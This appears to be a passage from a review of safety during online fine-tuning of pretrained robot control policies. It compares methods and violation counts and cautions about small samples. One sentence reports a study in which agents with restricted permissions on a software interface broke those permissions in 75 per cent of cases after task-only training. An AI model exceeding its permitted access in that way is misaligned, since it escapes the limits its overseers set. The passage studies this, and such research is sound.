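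The helicopter's teacher never flew in a gust, so the helicopter's initial response to one is a guess, and keeping it close to its initial behavior means repeating that guess. *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) describes a similar conflict for robots with faulty motors. If a worn motor delivers half the commanded force, the robot has to command twice as much as it did in its training data. A limit that holds it close to that data can keep it from learning to do so. Ayabe and colleagues remove the limit during live learning, which they do in a simulator, where falls are harmless.

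Engineers can loosen the limit only where they have another safeguard. In *Safety Correction from Baseline*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022) train a second policy to meet a safety constraint while otherwise staying as close as possible to a pretrained policy. A robot arm that would have pushed a cube straight through an obstacle can then learn to push it around the obstacle in a curve. But the method aims only to make the learned policy safe, not the training itself, so the arm may hit the obstacle while it learns.

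### Counting violations during live learning

Few recent studies count accidents while a pretrained policy is still learning, and those that do use different units:

| Study | Starting policies | Measure | Result with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, simulated cars | Chosen for being unsafe | Collisions per kilometre | 0, against 2.29 without it |
| Li and colleagues, simulated arm | Pretrained on mediocre demonstrations | Failed episodes in a million steps | 43.6% fewer, with 879 to 3,393 remaining |
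| Li and colleagues, real arm | Pretrained on demonstrations | Failing state-action pairs in 50 episodes | 73.1% fewer |
| Wendl and colleagues, real car | Cautious, from a simulator | Accumulated safety cost | Within the limit in five repetitions |

These figures don't show that one method is safer than another. At 25 km/h, 2.29 collisions per kilometre is nearly one a minute, so the filter was improving on very poor drivers. It also had an exact model of the cars, whereas the robot arm's predictor had to learn to recognize failures from examples. Wendl and colleagues started with policies that were already cautious, so much of the safety came from those policies.

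Two other recent papers address related but different questions. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports fewer violations during learning than competing methods, but it pretrains a model of the robot's physics rather than a policy. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) measures violations before and after training, but not during it, in agents with restricted permissions on a software interface. The violation rate was 27.1 per cent before training, 75 per cent after training on the task alone and 8.3 per cent with safety training.

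The real-world samples are also small. Five repetitions without a breach are consistent with a true breach rate of up to 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.
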